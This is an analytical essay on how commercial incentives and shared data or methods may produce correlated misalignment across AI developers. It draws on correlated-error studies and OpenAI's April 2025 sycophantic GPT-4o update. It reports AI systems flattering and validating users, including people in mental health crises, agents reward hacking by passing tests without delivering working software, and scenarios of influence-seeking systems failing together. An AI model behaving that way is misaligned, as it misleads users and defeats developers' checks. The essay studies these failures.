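# Commercial incentives as a shared cause of misalignment across AI developers

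## What it means for rival AI systems to fail for the same reason

Systematic misalignment is the part of the risk of faulty AI behaviour that has a cause shared across developers, so adding more developers does not average it away. The term comes from finance, where systematic risk affects a whole market at once, as a recession does, and idiosyncratic risk affects only one firm. Idiosyncratic misalignment likewise comes from one developer's own choices or accidents and is independent of misalignment at its rivals.

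OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies compete to sell the most capable AI systems, and many customers buy from more than one of them. *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* (Kahn, 2025) reports that the design-software company Figma built one product on Anthropic's Claude models and runs other features on OpenAI's and Google's. Customers mix suppliers mainly for quality and price, but doing so also seems to offer some protection, since a fault in one company's system may not be present in another's. That protection is weaker if the faults have a common cause, meaning a single factor that raises the chance of failure in several systems at once.

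Commercial incentives are one possible shared cause. Rival companies train their systems with different methods, but they gain revenue, investment or a lead over competitors from similar things: returning users, highly rated answers, agents that finish long tasks unaided, and early releases. Even without market influence, their systems could end up with matching faults if the companies train on the same data, copy each other's published methods or hire the same labelling contractors.

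### From what pays to what goes wrong

An AI system is misaligned when it reliably pursues or produces something other than what its users or developers would endorse on reflection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines misalignment more narrowly, as a model acquiring goals that conflict with its developers' intentions. The broader definition is more useful for commercial questions because a developer may intend a product to hold someone's attention for hours, and the user may still regret the time. It includes "on reflection" because people often enjoy an answer that they would not have wanted had they known more.

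Developers have no direct way to write "be helpful and honest" into a large model. Instead, they choose a training target, a measurable stand-in for what they want, and train or select models to increase it. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, each output gets a score (the reward signal), and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Most chatbots have been trained with a version called reinforcement learning from human feedback. As Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained to Fortune (2023), people compare a model's answers and say which is better, and the developer trains the model towards the sum of those judgements. Usually the developer first trains a second model on the judgements and uses it to score outputs, since no company can pay people to read them all.

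Model selection comes later and is cruder. A company releases whichever of several candidate versions does best on some measure, often in an A/B test, which gives two versions to two random groups of users and compares how the groups behave.

The claim that commerce can be a common cause of misalignment is a chain with four links:

1. The market rewards some outcome X.
2. The company measures a stand-in for X.
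3. Training or model selection raises the stand-in.
4. The system acquires a fault that the stand-in does not penalise.

A company that sells a chat assistant earns money from subscribers who stay, but it learns too late who has stayed, so it watches how users rate individual answers. If people rate an answer that agrees with them slightly above one that corrects them, training on the ratings produces an assistant that agrees too much, even though nobody at the company asked for that. Researchers call this fault sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or validating a user beyond what the facts or the user's interests support.

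The same chain applies to agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks without a person approving each step. The customer pays for working software, the company scores the agent on automatic tests, and the agent can learn to pass the tests without delivering working software, which is called reward hacking. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models this problem economically, with an AI agent that weighs its firm's profit against a "proxy score" that the firm's owner does not value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), whom Pinter cites, established conditions under which optimising an incomplete proxy leaves people worse off.

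Training an AI system on an imperfect measure of what its developers want can cause misalignment without any market. In one experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI systems that learned from people's feedback became more persuasive to the people judging their answers, yet their answers were right no more often than before. A university laboratory with no customers could get the same result. Commercial incentives give rival developers a reason to choose similar measures and to leave similar things out of them. One such omission is harm to the public. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) notes that hazards such as disinformation usually harm the public rather than the organisation that deploys the system, which gives that organisation a much weaker incentive to prevent them.

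Some faults do not stem from commercial incentives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes researchers training an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned to seek the location rather than the coin. A rival developer that had varied the coin's position during training would probably have avoided the problem, whatever its customers were paying for.

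### Why different techniques need not help

Amodei contrasted human feedback with constitutional AI, Anthropic's technique of training a model to follow an explicit set of written principles. The methods do differ, but if both aim at the same score, neither gets any signal about a fault that the score leaves out. Similarly, two driving schools with opposite teaching styles gain nothing by teaching night driving if their pupils all sit a test that doesn't include it. If a fault raises the score, the more powerful training method may find it sooner.

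A training technique helps when it changes what the model is trained to do as well as how it is trained. For example, a written principle against flattery, if training enforces it, penalises something that user ratings may reward. The company can still lose this benefit by releasing whichever version users liked best, so the training method alone does not determine what the company is optimising for.

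Some evidence suggests that technique matters in practice. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) tested language models on identical scenarios with and without ordinary business instructions to put profit first. With those instructions, models rated scenarios as less severe, and escalation to the governing board fell by 13.9 percentage points. Susceptibility varied widely between providers, which the paper interprets as a sign that safety training can protect a model but does not always do so. This is only indirect evidence about whether commercial incentives cause misalignment, because the study tested instructions given at the time of use, not incentives that shape training. Still, it is a reason not to assume that the same commercial pressure must produce the same fault in every developer's models.

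### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Suppose that n systems are equally risky. The harm from each has variance s², a measure of how widely outcomes spread around their mean, and any two systems have correlation r, which is 0 if their harms are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall together. The variance of the average harm is

s²/n + (1 − 1/n)·r·s²

If n developers each have one system, the variance of their average error is the sum of the n individual variances, each s², and the n(n − 1) covariances between different systems, each r·s², divided by n². The individual variances contribute s²/n, which shrinks toward zero as developers join the market. The covariances contribute an amount that approaches r·s². With r = 0, five developers cut the variance to a fifth and a hundred cut it to a hundredth. With r = 0.3, five developers leave 44% of it, a hundred leave about 31%, and it never falls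 below 30%. Researchers have investigated how large r is for real systems by comparing the mistakes of different developers' models.

A shared cause of failure can make it much more likely that all developers fail at once, even if each developer's own risk stays the same. Suppose five developers each have a 10% chance of producing a bad system. If their faults are independent, all five systems are bad with probability 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. Now suppose a common cause, such as a flawed measure that the whole industry has adopted, is present 10% of the time. Each system is bad with probability 0.8 when the cause is present and 0.022 when it is absent. Each developer's own risk is still about 10% (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.022), but all five systems are now bad about 3.3% of the time, more than 3,000 times as often as before. These numbers are illustrative and not based on measurements.

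| Outcome among five developers | Independent faults | Common cause |
|---|---|---|
| No system is bad | 59% | 81% |
| At least three systems are bad | 0.9% | 9.4% |
| All five systems are bad | 0.001% | 3.3% |

The average number of bad systems is 0.5 in both columns, but the common cause makes failures occur together. Most of the time, the industry with the hidden common cause therefore looks cleaner than the one without it, so a long period without failures is poor evidence that developers are independent. An auditor who examined one developer at a time wouldn't detect the common cause either, because each developer's risk is the same in both cases.

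Someone who relies on a single supplier also faces a 10% risk in either case. But when rival systems fail for the same reason, switching to a competitor helps less, and so does asking a second model to check the first.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, apply this reasoning to fleets of AI agents in finance. When all the agents run on one foundation model (a large general model on which others build products), they find that worst-case losses stay above a minimum level however large the fleet grows. Because the common cause they study is the shared model, they recommend limiting dependence on any one model. Buying from rival developers would reduce that dependence, but it would do much less to prevent shared failures if the rivals had each trained a separate model towards the same target.

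*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) describes the favourable case, in which every developer can aim at what the user wants and miss in a different direction, so that the errors scatter around the user's goal. With enough models, some weighted mixture of their objectives probably lies close to that goal, even if no single model is well aligned. The argument fails if the models all miss in the same direction. A mixture can strike the right tone if some assistants flatter too much and others are too harsh, but not if they all flatter too much. The variance formula would not capture a constant shared bias of this kind, because the bias shifts the mean, so r could be close to zero even if every system was off in the same direction.

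### Christiano's and Critch's arguments

Neither half of this idea is new. In AI safety, the half about measurement goes back to *What failure looks like* (2019) by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who said that none of his concerns were novel. Under the heading "You get what you measure", the essay describes a slower failure than the familiar picture of a malicious machine that takes its makers by surprise. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure over short periods, such as persuading somebody to vote for a candidate, but badly for helping that person decide whether the candidate deserves the vote. Machine learning widens this gap because it can try a vast number of strategies.

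In Christiano's business example, profit is a proxy for the value a company delivers to consumers. He expected profit to track that value less closely as optimisation grew stronger, until raising profit mostly meant manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. People would keep up for a while by spotting the problems and improving the measures. Later, the fixes would become too complicated for human reasoning, and finding them would itself require trial and error against some easily measured goal.

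He also warned of a "correlated automation failure", in which many automated systems go wrong together after a local shock. This warning concerns systems that have learned to seek influence and does not depend on how companies make money. He did not claim to know how often training would produce such systems.

The half of the argument about competition comes from Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Critch defines a robust agent-agnostic process as one that tends to run its course no matter which participants carry out which steps. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front.

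Critch's main scenario, the "Production Web", begins with software that automates management. Companies that hold back from using it fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with each other, and humans gradually lose control of them, which eventually proves fatal. Critch then retells the story with engineering automated before management, and again with banks that adapt to the new companies, and the ending is the same. All three versions involve competitive pressure to produce, which he treats as a control loop that favours fast producers over slow ones, regardless of which companies they are. Aligning or shutting down one company's system may therefore not be enough to avert the outcome. Critch wanted work on individual systems to continue alongside efforts to reduce the pressure. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who gave him input on the concept, explained in a comment that market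 structure (monopolies, regulation, unions) matters more in such cases than how particular firms behave.

These are scenarios, and three versions of a story with the same ending mainly show that their author finds the ending robust. They also do not explain where competition damages alignment, which it must do at some point, because a fully automated company whose AI was aligned would still use its resources for its owners. Christiano's measurement problem is one possible explanation, and the four-link chain in effect combines the two arguments. Critch himself accepted that competition plays out differently across industries and that races to the top have happened before.

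### The case that customers reward alignment

A race to the top needs customers who will pay for trustworthy systems, and some apparently do. "Businesses value trust and reliability," Amodei told Kahn. An executive at the software company Salesforce said that its customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed it towards Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure than its competitors. Amodei also argued that consumer companies tend to end up selling their users' attention to advertisers, which gives them a reason to make products addictive, whereas selling to businesses brings Anthropic's incentives around safety closer to its customers'. If he is right, commercial incentives differ across the industry, and developers' faults should vary with who their customers are.

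Amodei is describing his own company's sales pitch. Kahn's reporting also attributes Claude's success with businesses largely to its performance on tasks they care about, above all coding, so the revenue does not measure how much customers would pay for safety alone. Two months later, Fortune's *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (2026) reported that Amodei had admitted Anthropic has trouble balancing safety against commercial pressure.

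Anthropic's Kate Jensen described reliability to Kahn as a yes-or-no matter of whether the model does what the customer asked. Buyers can often check that, but it is much harder to check whether an agent used a trick to make its tests pass, or whether advice leaned towards what the reader hoped to hear. Competition for business customers could therefore steadily improve systems in the ways buyers notice while doing little about the problems they miss.

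Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI risk, takes the hopeful view furthest, arguing that market forces and regulation will shape the values of AI systems more than developers' own values do. Companies that ignore what customers want generally lose to companies that supply it, and he saw this pressure already shaping products such as GPT-4. He doubts there will be a distinct "first" general AI that a founding team could give its own values. He grants that the industry may become very concentrated, or that a government may take it over, and that either would give developers more influence. His argument assumes that somebody has solved the technical problem of alignment.

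Barnett's premise is surprisingly close to Critch's. If demand matters more than the character of the people in charge, then replacing a careless chief executive with a careful one changes little, and the demand that companies share shapes all their systems. That influence could just as well be good. Where customers can recognise a fault and leave because of it, shared demand leads every developer to remove it.

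The disagreement therefore depends on whether the stand-ins catch the faults, and Barnett has a separate reason for optimism. In an April 2024 entry in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes* (2020), a running thread, he wrote that alignment will probably be "somewhat easy", partly because judging an action is usually easier than producing one. He argued that people could then assess a system slightly smarter than themselves, set its rewards accordingly, and use it to help align the next. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that by this logic a chain of models starting from the primitive GPT-2 could oversee GPT-4. As he recalled the research, such bootstrapping had helped with chess puzzles but not at all with the reward modelling behind ChatGPT. Judging also turned out to be the hard part in the experiment where feedback made systems more convincing but no more correct. A subscriber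 who taps a rating button between other tasks is unlikely to judge more carefully than the evaluators in that experiment did.

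## How often models from different developers make the same mistakes

Multiple-choice exams are the easiest way to check whether models from different developers make the same mistakes, because every model answers the same questions and the correct answers are agreed. They also provide a baseline for judging the effect of commercial incentives. No customer wants wrong exam answers, so if the models do make the same mistakes, demand for those mistakes cannot explain it.

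### The same wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 language models. Most of their data came from two public leaderboards. Stanford's Helm covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. The other, run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, covered 349 models and 12,032 questions. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often both picked the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong. Restricting the count to errors matters because two accurate models agree on most questions by being right.

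When both models in a pair answered a Helm question wrongly, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each question has three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 12.7% by chance. On Helm, 97.5% of pairs agreed more often than chance, as did every pair on Hugging Face.

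Kim and colleagues then estimated which features of a pair of models predict agreement. Coming from the same company added 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm. Sharing a base architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face, the only dataset with that information. More accurate models also agreed more, especially on Helm. The estimates imply that two Helm models of average accuracy from different companies agree on about 60% of the questions they both get wrong, and that two models each one standard deviation more accurate agree on about 74%. On Hugging Face, the same increase in accuracy added only about 5 points. A customer who buys the best model from each of two companies may therefore get two models whose mistakes overlap more than usual.

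Models from different companies can be closely related. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models, but such close agreement is hard to explain without some link.

### Algorithmic monoculture

Concern about this kind of overlap is older than today's chatbots. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) studied what happens when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term "monoculture" comes from farming, where a single pathogen can ruin a region that grows only one crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that algorithmic monoculture can do harm even without a comparable shock.

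In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms take turns, in random order, to hire one person each from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own staff or use a more accurate algorithm, which gives both firms the same list. If both use the algorithm, the second firm to choose gets the second name on a list that may be wrong, whereas its own staff would have given it an independent ranking. The algorithm's advantage in accuracy has to be large enough to make up for losing that independence. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions on how the rankings behave, there is a level of accuracy at which each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, yet both would do better if both relied on staff. Part of the loss arises because a rival with a more accurate ranking leaves weaker candidates behind.

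Others doubt that the harm is large. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture poses no grave risk there. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that a shared algorithm can combine many separate estimates. In its simulations, this kind of algorithm performed best, firms using different algorithms came a close second, and an ordinary shared algorithm was further behind. But combining estimates helps because they are independent, so it offers less protection if the available models all make similar mistakes.

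Separate systems can also share components. In *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold credit Rishi Bommasani and colleagues with measuring in 2022 how often different systems reject the same people. That work supported the "component sharing hypothesis" that systems built on the same pre-trained model or the same data tend to reject the same people.

Kim and colleagues simulated hiring by firms that use different language models. They had 20 models rate 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description, and each simulated firm interviewed the top quarter of its applicants. If 20 firms ranked people independently, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When the 20 firms used different language models, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been poor fits for the job, so the figure may overstate how many were wrongly excluded. In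 a second simulation, each firm could hire only one person. Firms hired the best applicants most reliably when they used the latest models, because those models' greater accuracy outweighed the fact that their ratings were more alike than those of randomly chosen models.

### Forecasts of real events

Forecasting is closer than an exam to the way people use these systems, and the reported overlap is larger. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Spiro defined a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. The correlation between errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. Using the average correlation of 0.77 in the variance formula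 for a shared cause, averaging the three models' forecasts leaves 85% of the error variance, compared with 33% if their errors were independent.

The models may have seen some of the answers in training, since the questions dated back as far as 2019. Spiro flagged the 27.1% of questions that all three models answered correctly with more than 95% confidence. Without these questions, the average correlation was 0.78, so they do not explain the result. The check would miss a question whose answer only one or two of the models had seen.

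A bigger problem is that every model's error is measured against the same outcome. If two forecasters independently pick probabilities at random, with an average of 50% and a standard deviation of 20 points, and half the events happen, their errors have a correlation of 0.86. This is because both forecasts are usually too low when an event happens and too high when it doesn't. A correlation of 0.77 is therefore weak evidence that the models reason alike. Spiro contrasts it with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but those figures come from earlier research, not from people answering the same questions as the models. The résumé study has a milder form of this problem, since any quirk in a human rating affects the measured error of every model compared with it.

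In Spiro's data, all three models also overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Combining their forecasts would not remove this bias. Before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters on Metaculus had erred in similar directions by topic, with a correlation of 0.87 across five topics, but the resemblance disappeared for questions resolved after the release. Spiro infers that the models learned human biases from human writing. The evidence for this is weak, because there are only five topics and the same outcomes again enter both sides of the comparison.

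### Hard questions make independent models look alike

Two models can make mistakes on the same questions simply because some questions are harder than others. If half of an exam is easy and half is hard, two models of equal ability will both err more often on the hard half, even if their errors on any given question are independent.

| | Easy half | Hard half | Whole exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model's error rate | 10% | 70% | 40% |
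| Both models wrong | 1% | 49% | 25% |

Someone who knew only the overall error rate would expect both models to be wrong on 16% of questions (0.4 × 0.4). In fact, both are wrong on 25%. Differences in question difficulty alone have produced a correlation between their errors of (0.25 − 0.16) / (0.4 × 0.6), or about 0.38.

Kim and colleagues avoided this effect by looking only at questions that both models missed, but some wrong options are more tempting than others. If each model, when it errs, picks one tempting option 75% of the time and splits the rest evenly between the other two, two independent models will agree on 59% of their shared errors, almost exactly the average on Helm. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike.

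Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, examined how much this matters by reanalysing the two leaderboards with item response theory, a method from educational testing that models the chance of a correct response from the test-taker's ability and the item's difficulty. They treated every answer option as a separate item to account for tempting wrong answers as well as hard questions. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. Garg and Raghavan were questioning work they had contributed to, Garg to the leaderboard study and Raghavan to the original theory of monoculture.

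That could mean the models are nearly independent, but Jo and colleagues also showed that the method can hide a real common cause. The method estimates how hard each question is from the models' own answers, so it treats a blind spot that every model shares as a hard question. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably share architecture and training data, the models appeared almost uncorrelated. The correlation emerged as the researchers added other developers' models. They also proved that a statistical model of independence with enough hidden factors can account for any pattern of agreement. Whether AI systems agree "too much" therefore depends on which kinds of agreement the analyst regards as innocent and on which models and questions are sampled.

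The researchers concluded that some monoculture exists among the Hugging Face models, because the models fell into two clusters that seemed to reflect their developers rather than their accuracy or subject strengths. They could not tell whether the same was true of the Helm models. This limits the evidence on commercial incentives, since Helm is the leaderboard with the leading commercial models, including the GPT and Claude families.

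Smaller studies are inconclusive. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. After allowing for overall skill and for a preference for certain answer letters, Ali found only marginally more such grouping than expected, and the excess seemed to come from two pairs of near-duplicate models and one very small model. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs that GPT-4.1 and Claude models share confident errors, but its comparison covered only 46 questions from a graduate-level science exam, and it lists flawed questions among the possible explanations. Flawed questions could also help explain why more accurate models agree more. As real errors become rarer, mistakes in the answer key account for a larger share of apparent errors, and good models will agree on those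 questions because they are right.

This matters a great deal to anyone looking for the cause of shared mistakes, but it makes little difference to someone who asks a second model to check the first, since a mistake that both models make gets past the check whatever the reason.

### Which pairs fail together

Comparing pairs of models on the same questions avoids some of these difficulties, because every pair faces the same hard questions. Tieman and Markou (*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, 2026) tested whether models that write differently also make different mistakes. They collected about 50 answers from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well a compression program could shrink two models' answers together. Text with shared patterns compresses better, so this roughly measures how similarly two models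 generate text, regardless of its meaning. They then compared the models' wrong answers on ten unrelated sets of benchmark questions.

Pairs of models that wrote more differently shared fewer failures, even after controlling for ability and for similarity of meaning. The average rank correlation between difference in writing and shared failure was −0.216, with a 95% interval from −0.309 to −0.122. It was negative on all ten benchmarks but clearly distinguishable from zero on only four. On a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance, shared failure fell from 0.167 among the pairs that wrote most alike to 0.086 among those that differed most. The link is modest, and because the study is observational, it does not establish that choosing dissimilar models would prevent failures. It also does not identify what made the models similar, which could range from their training to the settings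 used to generate text.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) compared 130 models, pairing only models from different developers. Their similarity score is 0 when two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. More capable models were more alike, and the trend was steeper among instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow users' requests. The Falcon3 model scored about 0.04 against Meta's Llama and 0.02 against Mistral's model before this training, and 0.17 and 0.16 after it. Goel and colleagues suggest this may be because developers used similar instruction data.

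Goel and colleagues also compared models with different architectures. Before instruction tuning, two Falcon models with different architectures were more alike (a similarity score of 0.06) than Falcon was to the Llama and Mistral models that shared its architecture, which suggests that training data matters more. After tuning, the order reversed. The comparison involved only a handful of models, and the similarity score is one of the measures that shrank in Jo and colleagues' reanalysis, so the differences between pairs are more informative than the scores. Instruction tuning is the stage where developers shape a model to please its users. Greater similarity after tuning could come from shared data, shared methods or a shared idea of what users want, and exam answers cannot distinguish these causes.

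### Four possible causes

There was no market demand for this overlap, however much of it is real. Developers gain from high exam scores, which gives each of them a reason to avoid its rivals' mistakes. So when several companies' systems share a fault, commercial incentives are only one of at least four possible causes, and each predicts a different pattern.

- Shared data predicts shared errors even where nobody gains from them. Changing the training method may not help. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a small group of qualified applicants who happen to be missing from a common dataset. Every model trained on it may reject them, however many times developers retrain, because nothing in the data distinguishes the group.
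- A shared technique predicts differences between methods. If one way of learning from human feedback causes a fault, developers that use it should have the fault and a developer that uses another method should not, even if they all serve the same customers.
- A shared contractor or evaluator predicts faults only among its clients. If the staff of one labelling company favour long answers, models trained on their judgements will tend to be long-winded, and a developer that hires someone else should escape the problem. The leaderboard studies did not record who had labelled each model's training data, so they cannot test this.
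- A shared incentive predicts faults where they pay, such as flattery that raises user ratings, and fewer of them at companies that earn their money differently. It predicts nothing in particular about wrong answers in a chemistry exam.

The causes can also work together. A company rushing to release a product might buy the same ready-made training data as its rivals. If that data gives their models the same fault, the data is the direct cause and commercial pressure is an indirect one. Switching to another dataset would fix that fault but leave the pressure in place. The clearest test of incentives would compare developers that use similar data, methods and contractors but make their money in different ways.

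## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI published a detailed account of the training and testing, and employees later described the decision to journalists. The case can therefore show how a commercial measure comes to shape a model, although one company's mistake cannot show that its rivals share the fault.

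In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reconstructed the episode for the New York Times from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI's success depends partly on how many people use and pay for ChatGPT, and in early 2023 it hired an audience-measurement company to track use by the hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, said this was controversial at a company that had judged its work by whether demonstrations impressed people. By April 2025, the share of users who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure.

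### How OpenAI trains an update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, explains how the company turns a base model into the one people use. OpenAI first trains the model on examples of ideal answers, written by people or by existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning that combines several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. The choice of signals and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour.

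An update usually combines many small adjustments that staff have tested separately. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, the model's memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but in OpenAI's early assessment, together they weakened the "primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also thought that the user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because it sometimes favours agreeable answers.

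OpenAI did not reveal what the primary signal measured or what the weights were, but invented numbers can show how such a reversal happens. Suppose someone asks whether to quit a job and open a café that sells soggy cereal. One possible answer is candid about the risks and another praises the idea. The primary signal scores the candid answer 8 out of 10 and the flattering one 6. A new signal based on users' thumbs scores them 5 and 9. A second new signal, for how well an answer suits what the model remembers about the user, also scores them 5 and 9. (The second signal is an assumption made for the example, since OpenAI did not describe its memory change as a reward.)

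| Weights (primary, thumbs, memory) | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 0.8, 0, 0.2 | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 6.8 | 7.2 |

With either new signal alone, the candid answer still scores higher, so a team that tested the changes one at a time would approve both. With both signals added, the flattering answer scores higher. If w is the combined weight of the new signals, the candid answer leads by 2(1 − w) − 4w, or 2 − 6w, so it falls behind once w passes one third. The primary signal still has the largest weight in the last row, but the flattering answer wins because the primary signal separates the two answers by only 2 points, while users' approval separates them by 4. With enough training, even a small difference in score can make the model flatter users regularly.

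It is less clear how new the user signal was. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using thumbs data this way for the first time, since it had been collecting the data for years. But OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from a few days earlier, describes thumbs feedback as a normal part of how the company teaches its models.

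The Wall Street Journal later reported that GPT-4o had relied on user preferences from the start. ziyunli's blog post *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* quotes the relevant passages. ChatGPT showed users pairs of responses millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on a distillation of their choices, a method staff called "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. Some employees had warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept relying on them because GPT-4o was so popular. If the report is right, the April update's use of the thumbs signal took an established practice too far.

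### Why the launch tests missed it

Before the launch, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o and kept the few that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. They gave these to some users in an A/B test. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that a version known internally as HH stood out because users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily.

HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, for what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". A member of the team said that HH seemed off, too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users with extravagant language. The team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI described the warnings more mildly, writing that some expert testers found the model's behaviour "slightly off", that some were more worried about the change in tone and style, and that its hands-on testing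 did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The two accounts differ on how clearly anyone warned the company, but in both, testers had misgivings and the user data outweighed them. OpenAI wrote that it launched the model "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model" and that this "was the wrong call".

OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that work was not yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, and the company used tests for problems such as deception mainly to track progress.

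The A/B test was a poor substitute because it was not independent of the training. OpenAI says such tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between responses and patterns of use. A model trained on thumbs-ups will tend to do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its answers have improved. Users' preference for flattery could therefore have shaped HH and then helped it beat the other versions.

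OpenAI first said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help if people tire of flattery, but HH also did better on daily return, a longer-term measure than a reaction to one answer. Three months later, in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI said it cared less about time spent than about whether people had done what they came for. It still tracked daily, weekly and monthly return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". HH is a counterexample from OpenAI's own records, since users returned to it more often and the company concluded that it was worse.

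### The rollout and the rollback

OpenAI released the update over 24 and 25 April. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced on X that it had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users began complaining almost at once. One mockingly proposed a soggy cereal café, and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential".

By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as expected. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. Fortune reported that Altman said on Tuesday that the rollback was complete for free users and should reach paying users later that day.

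Teams at OpenAI met on the Monday to find the cause and concluded that they had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked. They also decided they urgently needed tests for sycophancy. The flattery violated OpenAI's existing Model Spec, under which the assistant was supposed to help users and not flatter them.

### Whether the market was to blame

There is better evidence that commercial incentives influenced the choice of HH than that they influenced its training, since training on people's ratings can produce flattery even without commercial pressure. When choosing between finished versions, OpenAI put a measured gain in something it wanted for business reasons ahead of a warning from its own specialists.

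Poor testing, which was specific to OpenAI, was also to blame. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, so a company in the same market could have had a test ready. But a company with a test may still ignore a bad result when users like the product. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a launch even when A/B results look good, which matters most when keeping the promise means losing users.

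The rollback is the best evidence that the market also punishes sycophancy. OpenAI's most vocal users hated HH, the embarrassment was public, and the company withdrew the version even though it had won its tests. Reputation is a commercial incentive too, and here it pushed OpenAI to act within a weekend. A company that cared only about how many users came back each day would have had reason to keep HH, unless that number had also collapsed, and OpenAI published no usage figures for those days.

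Milder flattery remained after the rollback because GG, the late-March version that OpenAI restored, was also sycophantic. Altman said that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and GG was one of them. In March, before the April update, HH, existed, he and other executives had already received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. The company did not replace GPT-4o as the default until August.

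The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and reported that the chatbot acted as a yes-man for some users throughout that spring and summer. These cases cannot show how many of the crises ChatGPT caused, but they suggest that public complaints are an unreliable guide to harm, since someone who believes the flattery has no reason to complain.

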